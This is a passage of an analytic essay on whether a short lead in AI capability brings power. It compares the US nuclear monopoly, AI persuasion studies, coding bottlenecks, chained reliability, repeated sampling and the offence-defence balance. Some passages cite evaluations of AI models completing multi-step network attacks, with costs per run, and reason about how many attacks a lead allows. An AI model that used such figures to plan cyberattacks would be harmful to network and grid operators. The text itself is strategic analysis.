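Graylin and Wu both cite the early American lead in nuclear weapons as evidence that being first need not bring dominance. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and held a monopoly for a little over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The ability to destroy a city with one bomb is a fixed threshold, and American bombs were just as destructive after the Soviet test as before it. But they began to lose their value for coercing the Soviet Union, because an attack could now bring nuclear retaliation if Soviet bombs survived it.

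The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it dropped two on Japan, within four weeks of its first test. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan on 8 August and an American blockade had already crippled the Japanese economy.

The United States gained much less from the Soviet Union. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority had control of atomic energy, and the Soviet government refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade only in May 1949, after American and British aircraft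 had supplied the city for months. It kept working on its own bomb throughout.

The monopoly may have deterred Soviet actions, but deterrence is hard to observe. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years, yet the Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe or shoot down the transport planes supplying Berlin. Fear of the bomb could explain this restraint, but so could exhaustion after the Second World War or a wish to avoid any war with the United States. The monopoly failed most clearly at making the Soviet Union change what it was already doing.

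### Acting before the period ends

One could reply that the United States had enough time to exploit its nuclear monopoly but chose not to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. On this view, even a few months of monopoly could be enough for a holder willing to act.

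The United States was short of bombs as well as time. Declassified figures put its stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States had been able to destroy a city since 1945, but four years later it still could not defeat the Soviet Union by bombing. It also overestimated how much time it had left. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

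A short period could be more useful with AI, because copying software is much faster than building bombs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Real networks would be harder to attack and more varied, but a lag of four to seven months would still leave time for very many attacks.

How much the leader keeps after its lead ends depends on how it used the capability. If it stole weapon designs, it still has them when the follower catches up, so even a brief lead could be enough for espionage. Control of a network lasts only until the defenders find the intruder, and engineers can usually restore a power grid after an attack. Using the capability widely can also shorten its useful life, since each attack that defenders detect shows them what to fix.

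A short monopoly is therefore most useful for making gains that are hard to reverse, or against an opponent already close to giving in, as Japan was in August 1945. It is much less useful for making a rival state keep obeying, because the threat weakens once the rival has the same capability. To keep the threat strong, the holder would have to stop the rival from reaching the threshold. In the 1940s that would probably have meant a war with the Soviet Union, and the Harmon committee did not expect atomic bombs alone to win it.

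## What a slightly better model adds

Many tasks, such as translating a document, writing a campaign message or fixing a bug, can be done well by either the leader's or the follower's AI, so the leader gains only by doing them slightly better. Some people expect this advantage to shrink towards nothing as AI improves, while others think small differences in quality can produce very large differences in results.

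### Saturation

A task is saturated when models already do it about as well as anyone could. If a model transcribes 99 percent of words correctly, a perfect model can improve on it by only one percentage point.

Returns can diminish long before that, because each further gain may take far more computing power than the last. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with no AI. Every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made the translators 12.3 percent faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, who had more room to improve.

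### Model size and political persuasion

Political persuasion is a more direct test of power, since it means changing the minds of people who may resist. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. In spring 2024 they had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. Then 25,982 American adults read a message by a model, one by a human researcher or none, and gave their opinion. They measured a message's effect as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between its readers and the people who read nothing.

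A model of average size in the sample, with about 38 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), moved opinion by 5.8 points. On the trend line the researchers had planned to fit, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. A curve that flattens out fitted the data better. The two strongest models in the sample, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters. Extended to a model with 30 trillion parameters, 100 times the size the researchers assumed for those two, the flatter curve predicts a gain of 1.25 points.

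Saturation probably explains much of this. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed at this, while the strongest already had the maximum score. Adjusting for the score weakened the link between model size and persuasiveness, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and warn that it can't establish the cause.

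The experiment measured returns to model size, which is only one source of capability, and used short messages from models not trained to persuade. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the ceiling at about 12 points and said that training for persuasion might raise it.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a message it had written. But size still added little, as ten times the training compute made a model only 1.59 points more persuasive. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, the study found no reliable effect of size. Even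 if the ninefold American advantage in computing power that Parrack describes all went into training one larger model, the trend would make it only about 1.5 points more persuasive.

How developers refined a model after its main training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to closed models from leading companies. A follower with a small model can therefore make up much of the difference by training it for the task.

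A third set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (preprint, June 2026, since revised). Leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

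The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

The 2026 results don't overturn the earlier ones, because the 2024 experiment compared larger models with smaller ones and the 2026 experiments compared AI with people. They do refute the idea that AI had nearly reached the limit of persuasion in 2024, when no model significantly outperformed the human-written messages. That limit applied to one short message. If the advantage over people comes from producing many claims quickly, a second-best model should have most of it too. Having AI makes a large difference to persuasion. Having the best AI seems to add little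 more, though the 2026 experiments can't settle this because they included no weak models.

A small advantage could still decide a close referendum if it lasted until the vote. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A 1.5-point advantage that faded at the same rate would shrink to about 0.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how AI companies could gain influence even when every campaign has the same model, by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A campaign that runs its own second-best model avoids depending on those decisions, and may accept losing a point or two of persuasion to do so.

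### Bottlenecks in software development

A better model can also add little when another stage of the work limits the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this using data on more than 100,000 software developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and followed three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

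With all three, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of related changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and their releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30 percent. People still had to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to release. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

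The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 means not easily. If the two inputs count equally, the standard formula for one stage of production is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI's output, H is human effort and Y is the result. Start with all three at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21 percent, and even an unlimited X raises it by no more than 26 percent. A rival whose model produces 10 percent more again, so that X is 2.2 instead of 2, gets less than 1 percent more from the whole process.

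The study was not a randomised experiment, measured software quality only indirectly, and left out software that companies write for their own use. But the pattern is strong and appears with each generation of tools. Slow adoption can have a similar effect on a whole economy, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) cites this as one reason the countries with the best models may not gain the most.

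A stage of work is a bottleneck only until the AI can do it. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, while the agents that came after it also took over some of the work at later stages. If the leader's model could review code reliably and the follower's could not, a small difference between the models might matter far more than the formula implies.

### Chains of steps

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 how small differences in quality can grow large. His O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a process needs all n of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole process succeeds with probability pⁿ.

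| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 0.9 points on a test of single steps, but it raises success over 100 steps from 37 percent to 90 percent. A further improvement to 99.99 percent adds only nine points over 100 steps, because ten were left to gain, but it adds 53 points over 1,000 steps.

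*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that short tests understate progress. The longest job a model can finish half the time, measured in steps, is roughly 0.7 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. To go from 64 steps to 128, a model's accuracy per step only has to rise from 98.9 to 99.5 percent. This may partly explain why METR's time horizons grow so much faster than scores on Epoch AI's index.

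AISI's 32-step network attack shows how this could separate a leader from a follower. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the newer Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, would complete each step about 98 percent of the time. Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten, would do so about 93 percent of the time. A difference of about five percentage points per step would thus lead to a 50-point difference in how often the models complete the whole attack.

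The steps in a real job vary in difficulty and affect one another. A model may notice an error and correct it, which weakens the chain effect, or become less accurate as a job goes on, which strengthens it. Repeated attempts can also make up for low reliability when a failed attempt does little harm. In an experiment with more than 500 managers, data analysts and consultants, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that larger models helped more with analysis than with carrying out procedures. We would expect the opposite from the chain argument. However, the researchers say their design may underestimate what current models can do as agents, so the result is only weak evidence against the argument.

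Kremer's formula also explains bottlenecks, and Demirer and his co-authors cite him for that purpose. Suppose people do 90 of the 100 steps and AI does ten, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. Raising the AI's success rate to 99.9 percent per step lifts overall success only from 37 to 40 percent. If AI does all 100 steps, the same improvement lifts overall success from 37 to 90 percent. A slightly better model therefore becomes more valuable as AI takes over more of a process, until the whole process rarely fails.

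### Markets that reward the best

In his 1981 work on superstars, another economist, Sherwin Rosen, described a different way for small differences to grow. Several mediocre performances don't add up to one excellent performance, so people will pay much more for slightly better quality. If a surgeon saves 10 percent more lives than others, most patients would pay more than 10 percent extra. In some markets, the best can also serve a very large number of customers at little extra cost, as a singer does through recordings, and so take most of the revenue. AI models fit this description fairly well because a company can run the same model for millions of users, although each use takes a noticeable amount of computing power, unlike playing a recording.

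Prices differ enormously. Sinolytics, a China consultancy, reported in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25, about 89 times as much. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests from applications to AI models, Anthropic's models handled 32 percent of tokens in June 2026 and accounted for 61 percent of spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens and accounted for less than 4 percent of spending, so customers paid roughly 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open-weight ones. Yet Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were only about four months behind in general capability.

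This premium may be falling. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* puts open-weight models at 36 percent of tokens and nearly 9 percent of spending in July. On these figures, the average token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model in June and about six times in July. One month's change on one platform is too little to establish a trend, and a change in the mix of models could also explain the drop.

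### What buyers are paying for

Some of the premium has little to do with measured quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same measured intelligence. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, another multi-model service, from May to September 2025. MIT Sloan reports that closed models handled close to 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and earned nearly 96 percent of the revenue. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle says that closed models cost six times as much on average and do not necessarily dominate because they are better. He and Yue calculate that switching to suitable open models could cut average spending by more than 70 percent. Habit, trusted brands and switching costs may account for much of what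 buyers pay.

Another possibility is that the benchmarks miss something buyers value. Lambert (2026) says in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak at tasks unlike those in their training data. A company running 100-step jobs would immediately notice the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent reliability per step, even though it would hardly change a benchmark score. The price data can't show how much of the premium pays for reliability and how much for a familiar name.

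How buyers divide their work fits the reliability explanation better. *State of AI* (2026) describes companies on OpenRouter paying for expensive models for critical tasks and sending light tasks to cheap ones. Vercel reports a similar pattern in *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), where a use's share of spending reflects how serious a wrong answer would be. Coding is less clear-cut. Lambert calls coding agents the first large market that will keep paying a substantial premium for better intelligence, whereas Vercel finds that they cost little per token. Both could be right, because agents use so many tokens that the bill can be large even at a low average price.

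Buyers also still want better models when the ones they have become cheap. A later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Firms used much of the saving to upgrade. The token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

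Rosen's theory therefore explains revenue better than it explains use. The best models earn far more per token, but a company can lose that premium at the next release, because the leading models change often and no single one is best for every purpose. A follower's models can even be used more than the leader's. Sinolytics found that Chinese models were processing more than four times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter, though free offers had inflated the total. An actor whose power depends on income from AI has good reason to want the best model, but one that wants its AI widely used may do better with a cheap one.

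### Telling which kind of task it is

For a task that either succeeds or fails, the most a better model could be worth per job is the share of jobs that fail because of the follower's AI, multiplied by the loss from each failure. If 10 percent of jobs fail and the AI causes one failure in five, even a perfect model would save only two jobs in 100. That improvement is hardly worth paying for when sorting email, but may be worth a great deal when identifying missile targets. For a task with graded results, such as persuasion, the gap between the follower's result and the best achievable result replaces the failure rate.

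The failure rate has to be measured over the whole job, because a model that is 99 percent reliable on each step still fails at 63 percent of 100-step jobs. Where people do most of the steps, or must approve the result before anyone can use it, they will cause many of the failures and delays, and a better model won't remove those.

If the leader is also the opponent, the follower has to measure its failures against the leader's AI. A bank's fraud detector might catch 99 percent of the fraud that criminals commit today, so a better detector would add almost nothing. If a stronger model lets the criminals get half of their attempts past the same detector, it is no longer good enough, even though its capability hasn't changed.

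## Using more compute or more copies in place of a better model

A follower whose model fails too often can use more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, instead of waiting for a better model. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can attempt the job many times while a checker picks out a success. Without a checker, the operator can take the most common of many answers, a method called majority voting. Several copies of the model can also split the job among themselves.

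### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2 percent of attempts and makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^200, or about 2 percent. It therefore has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though this is only useful if someone can recognise the success. For a 90 percent chance, this model needs 114 attempts and a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time needs 11, so a model with one-tenth the success rate needs roughly ten times as many attempts.

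In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, repeated attempts at real software issues from GitHub, where automated tests could check each fix. The model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt result of any system at the time was 43 percent.

Repeated attempts also cost less than single attempts with more expensive models. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total. In the same software framework, one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

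These gains are still much smaller than the formula predicts. If every issue had the same 15.9 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58 percent of them and 250 would have solved practically all. In fact, the model solves some issues almost every time and others hardly ever, so repetition helps mainly with the issues in between.

### Where repetition stops working

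If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Brown and colleagues gave eight small Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a competitive programming set, and none of the models solved any. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. An actor often can't tell beforehand whether p is very small or zero, so it may not know whether a large budget will make success likely or achieve nothing.

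Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason. Copies of a model have the same training, so a model that has learned a false fact about a piece of equipment will probably repeat the mistake in every attempt. Suppose a model's 2 percent average comes from solving a tenth of tasks 20 percent of the time and the rest never. Two hundred attempts would then solve about 10 percent of the tasks, rather than the 98 percent expected if each attempt had a 2 percent chance on every task. Mixing models should make the failures less alike only if the models have different weaknesses.

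Without a reliable way to check answers, a correct one may be useless because nobody can identify it. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 percent of problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote, or with a second model that scored the answers, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same increase in attempts. Voting fails when the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, and more attempts then make the wrong answer more certain to win.

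A checker that works well for a strong model may be too lenient for a weak one. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, 96 percent of the accepted answers are correct when the model is right 20 percent of the time. That share falls to 67 percent when the model is right 2 percent of the time, and to 9 percent when it is right 0.1 percent of the time. Extra attempts produce more accepted answers without changing these proportions, so a weaker model needs a stricter checker.

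In some contests, it is easy to check which attempts work. Someone breaking into a computer network knows when the attack has succeeded, and an engineer can test many designs in a simulator. But a government deciding how to answer an ultimatum cannot try out 200 replies. Persuasion falls in between. Hackenburg and colleagues built a model to pick the most persuasive replies, and although it judged them imperfectly, it raised a small model's persuasive effect by about half.

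### Trading training for inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much inference compute can replace training compute. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each of two players tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The models used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. Jones varied both the training compute and the size of the search during play.

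On a nine-by-nine board, a model trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade worked only within a range, because each trained model's strength levelled off as its search grew. More search therefore could not bring a badly trained model to perfect play.

Jones also found that a Hex-playing AI with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of games, which matches Tullock's ratio formula with m = 1. A small lead in compute therefore brings only a small advantage in Hex, but a simple board game is poor evidence about war or espionage.

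A developer pays for training once but pays for search with every answer. Suppose the leader spends $100 million on training and $1 per answer. At Jones's rate, a follower could match the quality by spending $10 million on training and $15 per answer. The follower saves $90 million on training but spends $14 more per answer, so it spends less overall if it needs fewer than about 6.4 million answers. A spy agency with a few hundred important targets might need that few, but a company serving the public would need more.

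The rate at which inference can replace training may be very different for language models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ord compared two OpenAI charts of scores on a mathematics competition and concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, a follower could make up for a large shortfall in reinforcement learning with a much smaller increase in inference. Epoch AI warns, however, that the charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, and that training methods have probably improved since.

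### Larger token budgets

More recent tests give models longer attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which even a small group of attackers could afford.

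Longer runs eventually waste money, because a model may have made a fatal error or reached a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular found that as budgets grew, the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) first fell and then rose.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes on cyber tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, its horizon was about four hours. The same increase raised the estimated horizon at the frontier from about two hours to 14. The weaker model could therefore overtake a frontier model limited to the small budget by using 20 times as many tokens. But when both had the large budget, the frontier's lead was about ten hours instead of one hour and 20 minutes, although the ratio between their horizons rose only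 from about 3 to 3.5.

The gains also depend heavily on the kind of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The table below shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks from raising the budget above its usual level.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
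|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results on the software tests improved little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench results improved almost not at all, even though they started from a tiny budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

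In a separate comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions helped models more when they were told whether each answer was correct. Their scores rose by 25.2 points with that feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Outside a test, an actor rarely has an answer key, so the smaller gain is the better guide to ordinary use.

Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, but the savings were uneven. A follower can gain some reliability by repeating attempts, but it may not gain the ability to do harder tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving before it reached the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it couldn't complete the remaining steps.

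### Many agents working together

Agents that share a job must spend some of their budget on coordination. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. They aimed to give each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so the study shows the effect of dividing up the work, not of adding compute.

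On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent scored 63 percent, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. Team members could research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the score fell from 57 to 17 percent when the agents worked separately. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, place the materials and craft it in three moves. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, two of which had nothing useful to do.

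Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This could favour a follower, whose weaker model might benefit from a team on a task that the leader's model already does well alone. However, their statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results, so the threshold is a rough guide.

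The token budgets may not have been equal either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the average token budget per trial but did not describe a strict limit for each trial. If a team of agents used more than its share of tokens on hard cases, its results would look better than they should.

Adding agents also becomes less efficient as a team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents in its application-development tasks. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than the additional agents saved. Thousands of copies are therefore more useful for thousands of separate jobs than for one job whose parts depend on each other.

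### The same budget on unsolved mathematics

A test on unsolved mathematics problems shows how much a better model can matter even with an excellent checker. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

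In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also ran Astra on the problems in less systematic tests. Counting the original attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck doesn't explain its success on them.

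The other models' failures are less conclusive, because the four models made only eight attempts in total at the two problems Astra solved. All eight would fail only 6 percent of the time if each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, but 66 percent of the time if each had a 5 percent chance. With a 5 percent chance per attempt, 45 independent attempts at one of the problems would have a 90 percent chance of solving it and would cost up to $13,500. Adamczewski and Bloom call for systematic tests of larger budgets, which could show whether the weaker models' chances were small or zero.

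Weaker models have matched a breakthrough before. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem from another Epoch AI collection, Epoch AI tested other models on it. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve the problem at least some of the time.

Spending more on Astra had limited effect. Additional attempts raised the total number of problems solved from two to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. So at least some of the problems Astra failed to solve were solvable within months, though it isn't clear how much of the difference came from better models and how much from larger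 budgets.

The Lean requirement may also lead to underestimates of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalise, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

### How long the extra cost lasts

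A follower that needs 20 times as many tokens today will need fewer later. Epoch AI's February 2026 analysis estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

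Costs are falling because developers train smaller models to match larger ones and teach models to reason more concisely, and because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, a twentyfold cost disadvantage would disappear in 16 to 22 months. After a seven-month lag, the same capability costs between a quarter and two-fifths of what the leader paid.

Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. There may also be a minimum size for a generally capable model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fall quickly for a given level of performance, but that much progress at the frontier has required more expensive models. A follower that always wants to match the newest model must therefore keep paying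 extra.

### Who has the compute to spare

The leader can use the same methods, and it usually has more chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The institute thinks this advantage alone would produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of it. Parrack estimates a smaller national advantage, about ninefold.

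A sixteenfold advantage in compute matters a lot when compute is scarce. Suppose both sides have the same model, which succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, and the follower has enough compute for ten attempts. The follower has an 18 percent chance of at least one success, while the leader, with 160 attempts, has a 96 percent chance. But if the follower has enough compute for 200 attempts, its chance is already 98 percent, and the leader, with 3,200 attempts, can do only two percentage points better.

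Whether the follower has enough compute therefore depends on how many answers it needs. At AISI's average of $10 per run, 200 attempts at one task would cost $2,000, which almost any state could pay. Making 200 attempts at each of a million tasks would cost $2 billion and tie up chips that the state might need for training. Qian notes that China is short of advanced chips and the memory that AI needs, so money alone may not be enough.

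Limited hardware can run more copies of a smaller model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they are based on frontier models, or billions if they are based on efficient open models. A follower can therefore run many more copies if it accepts a weaker model. The leader can also do this, using small models for easy work and saving its best model for the rest.

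A lower price per attempt can even make the weaker model cheaper per success, depending on the cost of checking. Suppose the leader's model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while the follower's costs two cents and succeeds 2 percent of the time. A model with success rate p needs an average of 1/p attempts per success, so if each attempt costs c to run and v to check, each success costs an average of (c + v)/p.

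| Cost of checking one attempt | Leader's cost per success | Follower's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 | $1 |
| $1 | $10 | $51 |
| $50 | $255 | $2,501 |

The follower is cheaper only if checking an answer costs less than about nine cents. An automated test may cost that little, but an hour of an expert's time does not. As models get cheaper, checking makes up more of the total cost, and the main advantage of a better model becomes that people have fewer bad answers to read.

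The need for speed or secrecy can also limit the number of attempts. Running attempts in parallel takes many chips at once, and longer reasoning may take too long for a missile defence system that has seconds to respond. In a cyberattack, each failure may alert the defenders. If they shut the attacker out after three failed attempts, a model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has a 6 percent chance of getting in, however much compute its owner has left. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of attempts has a 49 percent chance.

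## When defence is easier than attack

A defender who can shut out an attacker after three failures may be safe even with a worse AI. The offence-defence balance measures such advantages by how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. In an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, a state must invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* similarly compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

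### The lead an attacker needs

Suppose that defending multiplies a side's strength by d. If the leader attacks, it prevails only when the ratio of its capability to the follower's, A/B, is greater than d. A lead of L months gives a ratio of 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time in months, so the leader needs a lead of more than

T × log₂(d)

months. Here log₂(d) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to d, which is about 1.58 when d is 3.

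| Defender's multiplier (d) | Lead needed, doubling every 4 months | Lead needed, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 | 6.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 10 | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |

Chinese models lag by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. A lead of that length would be just enough to overcome a multiplier of 3 at the faster pace of progress, but far too short at the slower one. A follower could therefore become vulnerable because AI progress sped up, even if its lag in months stayed the same.

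If attack is easier than defence, d is less than 1, and the leader has to worry about the follower attacking it. When d is one-third and capability doubles every four months, anyone less than 6.3 months behind can successfully attack the leader.

### What the formula assumes

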